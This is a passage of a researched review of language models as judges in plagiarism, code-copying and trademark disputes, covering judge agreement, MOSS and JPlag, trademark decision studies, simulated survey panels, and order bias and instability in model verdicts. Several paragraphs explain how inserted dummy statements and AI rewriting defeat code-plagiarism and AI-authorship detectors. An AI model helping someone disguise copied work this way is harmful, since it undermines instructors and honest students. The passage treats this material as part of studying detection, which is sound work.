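| Problem | 20 of 40 | 83.0% | 87.5% |
| Motivation | 20 of 40 | 77.0% | 70.0% |
| Proposed approach | 19 of 40 | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Research plan | 18 of 40 | 79.0% | 72.5% |

The judge did well on the problem and the approach, which determine whether the whole idea is the same. Agreement was lower on the motivation and the research plan, which leave more room for interpretation. For research plans, it was 72.5% (29 of 40 pairs), with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 84%. Some of the disagreement comes from the model's inconsistency, since its runs on research plans agreed with one another only 79% of the time. More consistent runs would not necessarily be better, because a model can become less variable but more biased.

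Cohen's kappa makes the gap between the parts clearer. The judge labelled exactly half the pairs "same" on both problem and motivation, so chance agreement is 50% however often the people chose that label. Kappa is therefore (0.875 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.75 for the problem and (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.40 for the motivation. Zhong and colleagues report that on most parts the judge agreed with the majority of annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other, though agreeing with a majority is easier than agreeing with one person.

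Zhong and colleagues got an even split on purpose, by sorting pairs by the judge's own verdicts on problem and motivation and drawing equal numbers from each group. In ordinary use, the judge finds the same whole idea in fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs of proposals and papers it compares. A random sample of 40 would almost certainly have contained no match, and the judge could have scored nearly 100% by always answering "different". The even split tests the judge on hard cases, but it can't be used to estimate what share of its rare whole-idea matches are real. Anyone who used such a judge to screen papers for plagiarism would need to have people read a sample of those matches.

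Even a correct match would not establish plagiarism. Two of the six models that wrote proposals for this benchmark finished training before 2026, so they can't have copied the 2026 papers that the judge compared with their proposals. If one of their proposals shares an idea with such a paper, the idea arose independently in each. A committee would need dates and drafts to establish that, because the two texts would look the same if one had been copied from the other.

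### How MOSS and JPlag compare programs

Programming courses have relied on automated comparison for decades, partly because even a class of 50 has 1,225 pairs of submissions to compare. The best-known tools are MOSS (1994) and JPlag (1996). Neither looks for identical text, since a student can easily rename every variable.

*Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (Sağlam and Schmid, 2025) explains that tools such as JPlag and MOSS first convert each program into a sequence of *tokens*, which record what kind of step each piece of code performs and leave out the names. JPlag then looks for shared stretches of tokens longer than a set minimum. MOSS uses a method called winnowing, which *On Plagiarism and Software Plagiarism* (Folea and Slusanschi, 2026) describes as cutting the file into short overlapping runs of length k, called k-grams. MOSS keeps a selection of these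 as the program's fingerprints and looks for the same ones in other submissions.

This invented example has only six tokens, but it shows what the tools can and can't see through.

| Version of the program | Tokens | Runs of three shared with the original | Runs of two shared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | read, loop, test, assign, add, print | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Every variable renamed | read, loop, test, assign, add, print | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
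| Two useless statements added | read, loop, dummy, test, assign, dummy, add, print | 0 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

Renaming variables doesn't affect the comparison, but inserting two statements that have no effect breaks every matching run of three. A tool called Mossad automates these insertions. Sağlam and Schmid report that it can make a copied program less similar to its source than unrelated student solutions are to each other on average. Language models have made such rewriting even easier, because the student no longer needs to understand the program.

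Sağlam and Schmid tested two defenses in JPlag. One removes useless statements and restores reordered code to a standard order, and the other joins neighboring matches across small gaps. They measured how much these defenses widened the gap in median similarity between copied and unrelated pairs. The gap grew by up to 99.65 percentage points when the copies were disguised with inserted statements, but by only up to 19 points when AI had rewritten them, since a model can change a program's structure in many ways at once.

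Comparing shorter runs also helps detect rewritten code, as the last column of the table suggests. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026) found that comparing programs by their sets of short runs still works against paraphrasing by recent models, while a measure that depends on the order of the whole sequence did poorly. Code rewritten by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini was the hardest to trace, and code rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was easier. The drawback is that unrelated programs also share more short runs.

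### Why a high score is only a lead

Honest students often write similar programs. Folea and Slusanschi recount that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, and his colleague Dennis Ritchie once separately wrote the same 20-line program, character for character. School exercises are often even shorter. Dickey (2025), in *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming*, cites an analysis in which the similarity checker MOSS flagged 93% of submissions on some ten-line exercises, with no evidence of cheating, because the best solution has only one natural structure.

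Sağlam and Schmid object to fixed similarity thresholds because the normal level of similarity varies between assignments, so a researcher can choose a suitable cutoff only after seeing the scores. *PasteTrace* (2025), a study of introductory courses at the University of Hawaiʻi, treated a file as plagiarized when MOSS marked more than 40% of its lines as similar, and called that cutoff arbitrary.

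MOSS's maintainers present it as a way to find code that deserves a closer look, and say that "the argument for plagiarism should stand on its own" once somebody has examined the code. An instructor has to discount the starter code everyone received and the standard algorithm from the lecture, and give more weight to strange details, such as the same pointless variable in both programs. The instructor also needs to know what the course allowed. Dickey, who taught a competitive programming course at Purdue University for seven semesters, distinguishes copying from "whiteboard similarity", where students work out a solution together but write their code separately. Many courses permit this, and in Dickey's experience it rarely produces matching code unless the answer is very short.

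Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside the files. Dickey recommends brief interviews in which students explain their code and how they fixed its bugs. A student who can't may not have written it, but interviews take a lot of staff time and are hard to run in large classes.

No published study seems to have compared an LLM judge with instructors on whether students plagiarized code. Most research on language models and code plagiarism uses the models to disguise copying, or tests whether older tools can detect the disguised copies. A model could plausibly help instructors review the pairs that MOSS flags, because it can read the assignment, the starter code and both programs, and explain which similarities the task made likely. To test that, researchers would need pairs that instructors had already investigated, including many that MOSS flagged and the instructors cleared. The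 model would also need the course's rules on collaboration, and it would still lack whatever the instructors had learned from talking to the students.

### AI authorship is a separate question

A program that a chatbot wrote from scratch may not resemble any other submission. Dickey cites experiments in which ChatGPT's solutions were less similar to students' programs than those programs were to one another, so MOSS did not flag them. A student who submits such a program may have broken the course's rules, but there is no earlier program to compare it with.

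Detectors of AI authorship therefore look at the single text or program for signs of how it was made. Some measure how well a language model can predict the text or code. Others look for departures from the class's usual style, such as language features the course has not taught, although a student who learned to program elsewhere would show the same signs. *Argus* (2026) warns that a false accusation can harm a student, and notes that small changes to AI-generated code often defeat general-purpose detectors. Earlier work on prose had similar limits. Wahle (2026), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, reports that people averaged 78.4% at recognizing machine-paraphrased text and a neural model 73.4%. These scores do not measure whether people or the model could identify the original text.

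A researcher can steal an idea without using AI, or use a chatbot to polish the grammar of a paper without taking anything from anyone. Greiner-Petter and colleagues say that AI-generated text does not by itself imply misconduct, and that plagiarism detection should stay focused on the uncredited reuse of ideas and text. If a chatbot supplies an idea from someone's paper, the researcher may not know that a source exists. Northwestern University's *Policing Plagiarism of Ideas in Generative AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026) describes a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that weighs several ways to define plagiarism in such writing. Until institutions choose a definition, two careful committees could reach opposite verdicts on the same paper, and a model's verdict could match only one of them.

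## Can models predict trademark decisions or stand in for consumers?

Plagiarism committees usually work in private, but trademark tribunals publish thousands of decisions with reasons, so researchers have far more human judgments to compare a model with. Some researchers have a model read finished decisions and record what the tribunal found. Others build programs that predict part of a ruling from facts available beforehand. Others ask models to answer surveys as if they were shoppers, because the legal test for confusion depends on what shoppers would think. The highest score, above 99%, comes from reading finished decisions, and it is poor evidence that a model can judge confusion because the model only had to record the tribunal's finding.

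### Four thousand decisions and two factors

In *Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont* (2026), Thomas Reichert, a law professor at Southern Illinois University, examined whether all thirteen DuPont factors affect the result at the Trademark Trial and Appeal Board. He used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, to read about 4,000 Board decisions from 2000 to 2025. He included only disputes between two parties, not applicants' appeals against examiners, and left out cases that the Board decided on another ground, such as who had used the name first. Barton Beebe had tried something similar in 2006 by coding 331 federal court opinions by hand.

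Claude received one full decision at a time, with a definition of each factor. It scored each factor from −5 (strongly against confusion) to +5 (strongly for it) and quoted a passage to support the score. If a decision contained several comparisons, Claude scored each one separately. For example, if Reyes's publisher relied on both a series name and a logo, Claude would compare each with Harbour Light Tales and score them separately.

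Reichert then tried a simple rule that predicts confusion only if the similarity of the marks and the relatedness of the goods both favor it. The table shows the rule's results in the preprint.

| What the Board's findings favored | Comparisons | Board found confusion likely | Board did not | Rule was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and goods both favor confusion | 3,405 | 3,386 | 19 | 99.44% |
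| Only the marks favor it | 537 | 3 | 534 | 99.44% |
| Only the goods favor it | 538 | 1 | 537 | 99.81% |
| Neither favors it | 277 | 0 | 277 | 100% |
| Total | 4,757 | 3,390 | 1,367 | 99.52% |

The uneven split between outcomes does not explain this result. According to the table, the Board found confusion in 71% of comparisons, so always answering "confusion" would be right that often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.99 for the rule. Elsewhere, Reichert's preprint gives roughly 2,400 findings of confusion and 2,100 of no confusion, which does not match the table, but the rule would be far better than guessing on either count.

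The published version has slightly different figures, with the rule right in 99.55% of 4,651 comparisons. It also reverses the preprint's finding on the other eleven factors. In the preprint, adding them to a statistical model raised its accuracy from 99.37% to 99.79%. The published version used cross-validation, which tests a model on cases that weren't used to fit it, and found that the extra factors lowered accuracy from 99.46% to 99.18%. The small gain in the preprint was probably due to overfitting, meaning that the model had fitted chance patterns in those particular cases.

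The rare exceptions mostly involved very weak or very famous names. In one, the Board found no likely confusion between two Mexican restaurants called El Burro, because eleven other businesses used the name and diners would not connect it with any one of them. In another, the maker of Trek bicycles won a case over Trek snack bars even though the goods were quite different. The Board reasoned that people who saw the bars in a bike shop would assume the bicycle company had sponsored them.

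The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Board, now supports part of the rule. In *Fuente Marketing v. Vaporous Technologies*, decided in April 2026, a cigar company that owned the letter X as a trademark objected to another company's plan to use a stylized figure made of two crossing lines for vaping products. The court held that a single DuPont factor can be enough to rule out likely confusion.

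### Why the rule is not a judge

Reichert's rule uses only what the Board wrote about the names and goods, not the names and goods themselves. Suppose Reyes's publisher opposes the registration of Harbour Light Tales, and the Board writes that the names are very similar and the goods identical. The result is easy to guess from those two findings. Before Claude read them, the judges had already done the difficult part, which was deciding that "Tales" adds little, that buyers remember "Harbor Light", and that a gift-buyer would not notice the spelling.

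Judges' findings on individual factors may also depend on the verdict. Beebe described judges as "stampeding" the less important factors into line with the result, and Reichert uses this to explain why those factors add nothing to the prediction. But a judge who has concluded that nobody would be confused might just as easily describe the two names as less alike, in which case the similarity finding would partly result from the outcome it appears to predict.

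Claude could have added to the problem, because it read each decision in full, including the result. The result might have influenced how it interpreted the Board's language about similarity where that language was ambiguous. Reichert could test this by removing the result from a sample of decisions and having Claude score them again.

*Interpretable Low-Resource Legal Decision Making* (Bhambhoria, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows how well a court's findings on individual factors predict its decision. Lawyers labeled judgments of the EU's General Court on five points: similarity of the goods; visual, phonetic and conceptual similarity of the marks; and how much attention buyers pay. Other lawyers, who saw only the labels, predicted the outcomes with a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "confusion" and "no confusion") of about 86%.

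The lawyers did well, but not nearly as well as Reichert's two-factor rule. The two studies involve different courts and different law, and Bhambhoria and colleagues attribute some of the errors to mistaken labels and split decisions. Another likely reason is that the lawyers had to weigh three kinds of similarity themselves, such as when two names sound alike but mean different things. In Reichert's data, the Board had already done this weighing, because DuPont's first factor covers appearance, sound, meaning and overall impression together.

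### Eleven thousand federal opinions

Reichert's second study, *Factors and Fictions*, covers the federal courts, which hear infringement suits. Tushnet's *IPSC Breakout Session 3 Trademark Confusion & Consumer Perception* describes the version Reichert presented at a conference in August 2026. A language model read about 11,000 opinions from 1970 to 2025 and recorded which factors each court discussed, which way each factor pointed and how strongly. The courts discussed an average of 6.35 factors per case.

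The same two factors predicted 93.5% of the outcomes. The figure was fairly steady across regions and decades, apart from the Eighth Circuit, where there were few cases, and a dip in the 1990s that Reichert thinks may come from disputes over internet domain names. The 6.5% error rate is more than ten times the rate at the Board. Reichert found that defendants sometimes won despite similar marks and related goods when nobody had actually been confused, buyers were careful, the mark was weak or the defendant had chosen the name in good faith. Plaintiffs sometimes won with less similar marks or less related goods when their own mark was famous or the defendant had acted in bad faith.

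Reichert also had 1,002 of the model's codings checked by hand. The checkers agreed with the model on the direction of every factor and on 97% of the weights. The 95% confidence interval for agreement on weight is about 96% to 98%, although codings from the same opinion are not fully independent. This is good evidence that a current model can extract what a court found. It would be stronger if the checkers scored the opinions before seeing the model's answers, because people tend to accept a plausible score they are shown.

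After reading the first study, trademark scholar Rebecca Tushnet had warned about mixing registration and infringement cases. In *Reading list and comments*, Tushnet (2025) explains that the Board decides whether a name can be registered and considers the question largely in the abstract, while a court in an infringement suit looks at how the products are really sold. Evidence of actual confusion or bad intent is therefore much rarer at the Board. In Reichert's preprint, only 16.3% of comparisons included evidence of actual confusion that counted for either side. A factor cannot predict much if the parties seldom have evidence on it, so actual confusion may still matter in court even though it predicted Board decisions poorly. The abstract of the published article limits the claim to registration disputes.

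### McKenna's objection

At the conference, the law professor Mark McKenna raised the more basic problem that the degree of similarity between two marks is "not found in nature", as Tushnet records the remark. Judges use everything else they know about the market to decide how similar the marks are, rather than comparing them side by side as they would in a copyright case. A factor can therefore affect the result without improving a statistical prediction, because the similarity finding already reflects its influence.

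Suppose thirty publishers sell children's series with "Harbor" in the name. Buyers have learned to look at the other words, so a judge finds Harbor Lights and Harbour Light Tales only moderately similar. Without the other publishers, the judge would have given a different similarity score. The crowded market therefore affects the result through the score, but it would seem to have no effect in Reichert's data because the score alone predicts the result.

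Reichert replied that he was measuring opinions, not the reasoning process. McKenna accepted this but pointed out that Reichert's proposed reforms depend on how judges reason. One reform would limit the early exchange of evidence to the two main factors, which could deprive the judge of the context needed to assess them. Reichert agreed that a crowded market can change how similar two marks seem.

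Reichert's reply defends his statistics well, but McKenna's point matters more for anyone building an LLM judge. If McKenna is right, the model would need more than the two names and the two lists of goods, even though the two-factor rule might suggest those are enough. It would also need the evidence on competing names, advertising, prices and shops that the human judge used to assess similarity.

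### Predicting how similar an office will find the goods

A real prediction must use information available before the ruling. *Automatic similarity detection for trademark* (2026), published in *World Patent Information*, does this for one of the two main findings, whether the goods and services are similar. It uses 107,570 records from 2012 to 2024 showing whether the European Union Intellectual Property Office treats particular pairs as similar.

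The program turns each description into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with related meanings. The researchers adjusted these embeddings using the office's records, then combined them in a neural network with information about the context of each decision. They did this so that the program would learn the office's own rules as well as the meaning of the words. General knowledge of language is probably enough to infer that soap is closer to shampoo than to ice cream, but not where the office draws the line between similar and dissimilar goods.

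The combined model's F1 was above 90%, compared with at most 70% for earlier approaches. Simpler models, such as decision trees, scored between 80% and 90%, but an expert can follow how they reach a result. These scores would mean little if 82% of the pairs were similar, because a program that always answered "similar" would then also reach 90%. Such an unbalanced data set is unlikely if the researchers tested the earlier methods on the same records, since those methods scored much lower.

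The verdict depends on the finding on marks as well as the finding on goods, so predicting the goods finding well is not enough to predict the verdict. Suppose a model predicts each finding correctly 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated. It will get both right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. Some of its mistakes will not change the verdict, because the claim fails if either element is missing. But Reichert's rule cannot correct a wrong finding, however reliably it turns correct findings into verdicts.

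### Ranking how distinctive a name is

The decision also depends on the strength of the earlier mark. American lawyers sort names along a scale called the Abercrombie spectrum. Generic terms, such as "Picture Books" for picture books, are at the bottom, and nobody can own them. Descriptive names come next, followed by suggestive names, which hint at the product, arbitrary names, which use an ordinary word for something unrelated, and invented words. The boundary between descriptive and suggestive names is especially important because a descriptive name gets protection only once buyers associate it with one source.

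Xu and Ashley (2025), in *Label-Free Distinctiveness*, replaced the categories with a continuous score. As Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, describe the method, Xu and Ashley generated artificial "anchor" names from every part of the spectrum. Language models then judged which name in a pair was more distinctive, comparing the anchors with one another and with real marks. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts such judgments into scores:

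probability that A beats B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If Harbor Lights had a score of 2 and a rival series called Seaside Stories had a score of 1, the formula would predict that Harbor Lights wins 73% of comparisons between them. The method finds the scores that best fit the results of many such comparisons, much as a chess rating comes from a player's wins and losses. It needs no human labels to do this.

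Xu and Ashley then compared their scores with experts' classifications of 95 marks. The rank correlation was 0.718 and the ordinary correlation was 0.724, where 1 would be perfect, so the models had learned a good deal about what lawyers consider distinctive. But generic terms are easy to tell from invented words, and this can raise the correlation across the whole spectrum. The correlation does not measure how often the scores correctly separate descriptive names from suggestive ones, where most of the legal difficulty lies.

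Mukherjee and Chang object that systems like this forecast a legal conclusion instead of measuring how far a name differs from others, and that they have the same limits as the human judgments they imitate. But a forecast is what a lawyer needs when trying to find out what an examiner will decide. The objection is stronger if someone uses the score to argue that an examiner was wrong. The scores also don't measure how well buyers know a name. Harbor Lights might be only mildly distinctive as a phrase but a very strong mark after ten years on the bestseller lists.

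### Whose judgment should a model copy?

All these programs take a tribunal's or an expert's judgment as the reference answer. Whether that is the right target depends on whether likelihood of confusion is a question of fact or of law. According to Tushnet's conference notes, the law professor Andrew Michaels distinguished the factual question of what will happen in the world from the legal question of whether confusion is likely enough to justify liability. Most federal appeals courts treat likelihood of confusion as a question of fact, but a minority, including the Second Circuit, treat it as a question of law based on underlying facts.

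In June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *RiseandShine v. PepsiCo*, and Reichert (2026) responded with a paper on who decides trademark confusion. If confusion is a fact about buyers, a model that predicts judges perfectly will also reproduce every mistake they make about buyers. A better test would compare the model with buyers, whom litigants usually study through surveys.

### How a confusion survey works

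In a typical confusion survey, a *test group* sees the product the plaintiff objects to, and a *control group* sees a similar product without the disputed feature. Both groups answer the same questions about who makes the product and whether its maker is connected with, or has permission from, another company.

The control group is necessary because some people will name the plaintiff no matter which product they see. They may be guessing, they may know only one brand in the category, or the question may have suggested the answer. In an invented survey for Reyes's publisher, the control book has the same cover as Cole's, but its series title is Lantern Bay Tales.

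| | Test group: Harbour Light Tales | Control group: Lantern Bay Tales |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 200 | 200 |
| Thought it came from, or had a connection with, Reyes's publisher | 60 | 24 |
| Share | 30% | 12% |

The estimate of confusion caused by the name is the difference:

net confusion = 30% − 12% = 18%

With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 26%. The choice of control matters as much as group size. A control called Harbor Night Tales would confuse many of the same people and make the net figure too small. A cookbook would confuse hardly anyone, so the net figure would include confusion caused by the style of the cover or by both products being picture books, rather than by the name.

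The wording of survey questions is a problem too. Tushnet, Chris Sprigman and Stephan Tontrup are studying what respondents understand by legal terms such as "affiliation" and "connection". Somebody who sees a can of Poppi Lemon-Lime might think of Sprite and truthfully report a connection, without believing the two companies have anything to do with each other. The survey would count this answer as confusion. The researchers plan to teach respondents the terms first and see whether the results change.

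Confusion surveys are also expensive, usually costing $30,000 to $150,000 according to Reichert's preprint, so there is good reason to try *simulated respondents*, language models that answer as if they were consumers of a given age, income or other characteristic. But a simulated panel must do more than produce the most common answer. In the invented survey, 70% of the test group were not confused. A model that always gave the majority's answer would produce 0% confusion in both groups, and so a net figure of zero, even though it had correctly predicted what most people think.

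### What "90% of human reliability" means

*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence for simulated consumers. In 57 surveys, a total of 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product, from 1 to 5. The researchers gave GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the same product descriptions, usually as images, and told them to answer as people with the respondents' demographic profiles.

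When asked directly for a number from 1 to 5, the models nearly always chose 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most people chose 4 or 5. Maier and colleagues therefore had the models write a short answer in their own words, such as a sentence about whether they would try the product. A separate program compared each answer with five reference sentences, one for each point on the scale, and assigned a probability to each point according to how close the meanings were. A lukewarm answer might become a 40% chance of a 3, a 30% chance of a 4 and smaller chances of the rest.

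With this method, the simulated panels reached about 90% of what the paper calls human test–retest reliability. This does not mean that they got 90% of the answers right. For each survey, the researchers repeatedly split the human respondents into two random halves. They calculated how well the two halves agreed on which products were more appealing, and how well the model agreed with one of the halves. The score is:

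correlation attainment = correlation between model and people ÷ correlation between two halves of the people

If the two halves correlated at 0.70 and the model correlated with people at 0.63, the score would be 0.63 ÷ 0.70 = 90%. Dividing by the human ceiling is fair, but the name is slightly misleading because nobody answered the same survey twice.

Maier and colleagues also measured how closely the spread of answers matched the human spread, where 1 is a perfect match. Using written answers raised GPT-4o's score from 0.26 to 0.88. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Gemini received no demographic information, its spread came even closer to the human one, at 0.91, but its correlation attainment fell from 92% to 50%. It gave close to the usual mix of 4s and 5s but was worse at telling better products from worse ones.

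That result is a warning for trademark surveys. A simulated panel could report a believable 15% confusion for every pair of brands, because such results are common, and still be useless for deciding whether a particular pair is confusing. To be useful, it would have to report more confusion for Harbour Light Tales than for Lantern Bay Tales, by about the right amount.

The study has other limits. All the products were of one broad type, and people liked nearly all of them, with average ratings clustered tightly around 4. The models reproduced human differences by age and income fairly well, but those by gender and region less well. Two of the nine researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells such products, and the other seven work for PyMC Labs, a consultancy. Most importantly, the study measured purchase intent, which concerns what a person wants, whereas confusion is a mistaken belief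 about who made something. That mistake may be hard to reproduce with a model that can identify the real maker.

### Recognizing a logo and reacting to it

Trademark disputes often depend on packaging and logos, and Tsai and Lai (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Perceiving*, found that simulated consumers did much worse with these. They reran six well-known marketing experiments with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026. Each simulated respondent had a demographic profile, saw one of the original images, rated the product and explained the rating.

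Both models detected the visual differences, reliably rating angular logos as more angular and saturated colors as more saturated. But neither reproduced more than two of the six effects that the original studies had found in people. In one experiment, people had expected a sofa to be more comfortable if the brand had a circular logo. GPT-4o-mini gave the opposite answer and explained that an angular logo suggested better support. GPT-5.4-mini's answers about comfort matched people's, but all its simulated respondents who saw the circular logo gave the sofa identical durability ratings.

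Tsai and Lai then told the models about the original study's theory or its results. This moved the average answers closer to the human ones, especially for the newer model, but even the best versions had less than half the spread of the human answers. Changing the age and gender of the simulated respondents did not help. To use this method in a trademark survey, the parties would first need to know how confused people are.

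The lack of variety in simulated consumers' answers is a particularly serious problem when measuring confusion. If a model gives nearly the same answers when it simulates a hurried gift-buyer and a careful librarian, its simulated panel cannot show which buyers are at risk of being confused or how many there are.

These results may understate what the best models can do. Both models tested were small, cheap versions, and a larger model might make more of the associations that people make. The human results are also uncertain, since the original experiments had between 69 and 220 participants, and Tsai and Lai treat them as a benchmark, not as the absolute truth. They also point to better results with text, citing a study in which a language model predicted the outcomes of 70 survey experiments about as accurately as a pool of human forecasters. Simulated respondents might therefore be better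 suited to a dispute over two names in plain type than to one over the shape of a bottle.

### Planning a survey and replacing one

In *Synthetic surveys as early-stage analytical tools for survey work in litigation*, Weemaes, Sappenfield and Giri (2026) recommend simulated panels as "exploratory instruments" that help lawyers decide whether to commission a human survey and how to design it. They do not propose them as evidence. All three are economists at the Brattle Group, a consulting firm that supplies expert witnesses. A legal team could test several versions of a question overnight, look for wording that seems to lead people toward one answer, and then pay for a single survey with real respondents. In some cases, a simulated panel might replace part of a human pilot study.

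Brattle's economists sell survey expertise, so they have an interest in keeping human surveys, but their caution is consistent with the results on logos. They also worry that a model may copy errors in the surveys it learned from. For example, people exaggerate qualities that others admire, and it is unclear whether simulated answers preserve, reduce or increase that exaggeration. Weemaes and colleagues are running a study to find out.

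Even using a simulated panel to plan a survey needs testing, because the panel can help find slanted questions only if they affect it roughly as they affect people. The deliberately slanted surveys about Reese's and OxiClean by Zhang and colleagues would be a good test. If calling the lookalikes "copycats" raised people's similarity ratings but not the model's, a lawyer who relied on the model would wrongly conclude that the wording didn't bias the answers.

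Neither Maier and colleagues nor Tsai and Lai asked their simulated consumers who had made a product, which is the question a trademark survey has to ask. Researchers could test this directly by giving people and simulated respondents the same questions and pictures, with a test group and a control group for each, and comparing the two net figures. They should also record "don't know" answers and confidence, since Beebe and colleagues found that many apparently confused people were only guessing. A new survey would be better than a famous one from a lawsuit, because the published result may be in a model's training data. Researchers would also need at least two human panels, because surveys of people can differ widely. The two Pretzel Crisps surveys found 55% and 27%, so a simulated result of 40% would have been closer to each of them than they were to each other.

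## Do order, wording and advocacy change a model's verdict?

Anyone who asks a model to judge a dispute has to choose the wording of the question, the order of the works and the arguments to include. A verdict on *Otto* and *Bramble* should not depend on these choices unless they change the legal question, and it should not change when somebody asks again. No published study seems to have tested all of this on copyright, plagiarism or trademark disputes. The best evidence comes from other legal questions, mainly federal appeals and insurance claims, and from comparisons of chatbot answers, summaries and school essays. The effects in similarity disputes could be larger or smaller.

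### Asking the same question again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used 500 hard cases from the US federal appeals courts, each decided by a two-to-one vote. The cases were not chosen for being about similarity. OpenAI's o1 model summarized the facts in three paragraphs and each side's best arguments in one paragraph, and changed the names so that other models would be less likely to recognize the case. The researchers then asked three models which side should win, 20 times per question, at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 picked each side at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

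Even at temperature 0, the calculation behind a model's choice of words can vary slightly. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that different servers may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, which may change the rest of the analysis.

A question counts as "unstable" if even one of its 20 answers differs from the rest, so the percentages can make the models seem less consistent than they are. Suppose a model gives its less common answer 5% of the time. The chance of 20 identical answers is about 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the question has a 64% chance of counting as unstable, even though someone who asked once would have a 95% chance of getting the usual answer. GPT-4o and Gemini, but not Claude, had a disproportionate number of questions with only a few odd answers.

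A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently. In a commercial speech case, for example, they upheld a restriction when they thought it went no further than necessary and ruled against it when they thought it went too far. Substantial similarity leaves at least as much room for judgment, so a well-reasoned opinion in Cole's favor is little evidence that the next run would also favor him.

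Newer models seem more consistent. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, repeatedly gave models the facts of 15 split appeals without any arguments from the parties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 95% to 97% of the time, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 89% to 93% of the time. Two small models did so only 71% and 72% of the time. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 16 models compare chatbot answers three to five times at temperature 0. Average test–retest reliability, where 1 means perfect repetition, was 0.94 on a standard set of comparisons and 0.91 on a harder one.

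One remedy is to ask the model several times and take the majority answer. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested this with three openly available models that checked whether summaries were faithful to news articles. It also tested turning off random sampling so that a model always gave the same answer. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on summaries that people judged faithful and its accuracy on those they judged unfaithful.

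| Model | One run, on average (%) | Majority of three runs (%) | One fixed answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

Fixing the answer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation between runs. This is weak support for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that consistency trades off against agreement with people. The gain from voting, 1.2 to 2.5 points, is more convincing.

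Voting across runs makes the model's usual answer more likely to be the final verdict, so it helps only if the model is usually right about the case. If each run has a 70% chance of being right and the runs are independent, a majority of three is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If each run has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

Using several different models can remove more of the randomness. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's data, only 24 of the 500 questions were unstable for all three models, and most of the instability was specific to one model. But pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of their answers, while each model agreed with the court only 46% to 54% of the time. Low accuracy is not surprising, because the judges had also been divided on these cases. But a panel of these models could have been nearly unanimous while predicting the court's decisions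 little better than chance.

### Which side comes first

A model with position bias tends to favor whatever it reads first or last. The usual test is to run every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. In an invented example, a model decides 100 copyright disputes after reading a page of argument from each side.

| | Defendant's page first: claimant wins | Defendant's page first: defendant wins |
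|---|---|---|
| Claimant's page first: claimant wins | 38 | 14 |
| Claimant's page first: defendant wins | 6 | 42 |

Changing the order changes the verdict in 14 + 6 = 20 of the 100 disputes, so the *flip rate* is 20%. In 14 of them, whichever side came first won both times, and in the other six, whichever side came second did. Over all 200 runs, the first side won 52 + 56 = 108 times, or 54%. A researcher who reported only that this is four percentage points above an even split would miss most of the problem, because flips in opposite directions partly cancel out.

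Some of the 20 flips might have happened without any change of order. If 12 verdicts also change when the model is given the same order twice, reversing the order has added only about eight flips. An order-swap test therefore needs a second test that repeats the same order for comparison.

Norman and colleagues measured the overall tilt in 21 models that compared chatbot answers. It was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. They measured flip rates for 16 models, and the median was 9% on the standard set and 17% on the harder one. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the 16, with a test–retest score of 0.992, so running it again would have produced the same biased answers. The researchers turned off reasoning in the models that normally reason before answering, so those models might do better in ordinary use.

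The direction of the bias can change with the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026), which had the same model compare summaries, found 329 comparisons in which order affected the verdict, and in 273 of them the model chose whichever summary came second. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), Brocai and Becker found that when swapping the order changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict on which of two school texts was easier to read, the model favored the first one 97% of the time. With student essays, it favored the first only 3% of the time. A bias measured on chatbot answers therefore can't simply be subtracted from a model's verdict about picture books.

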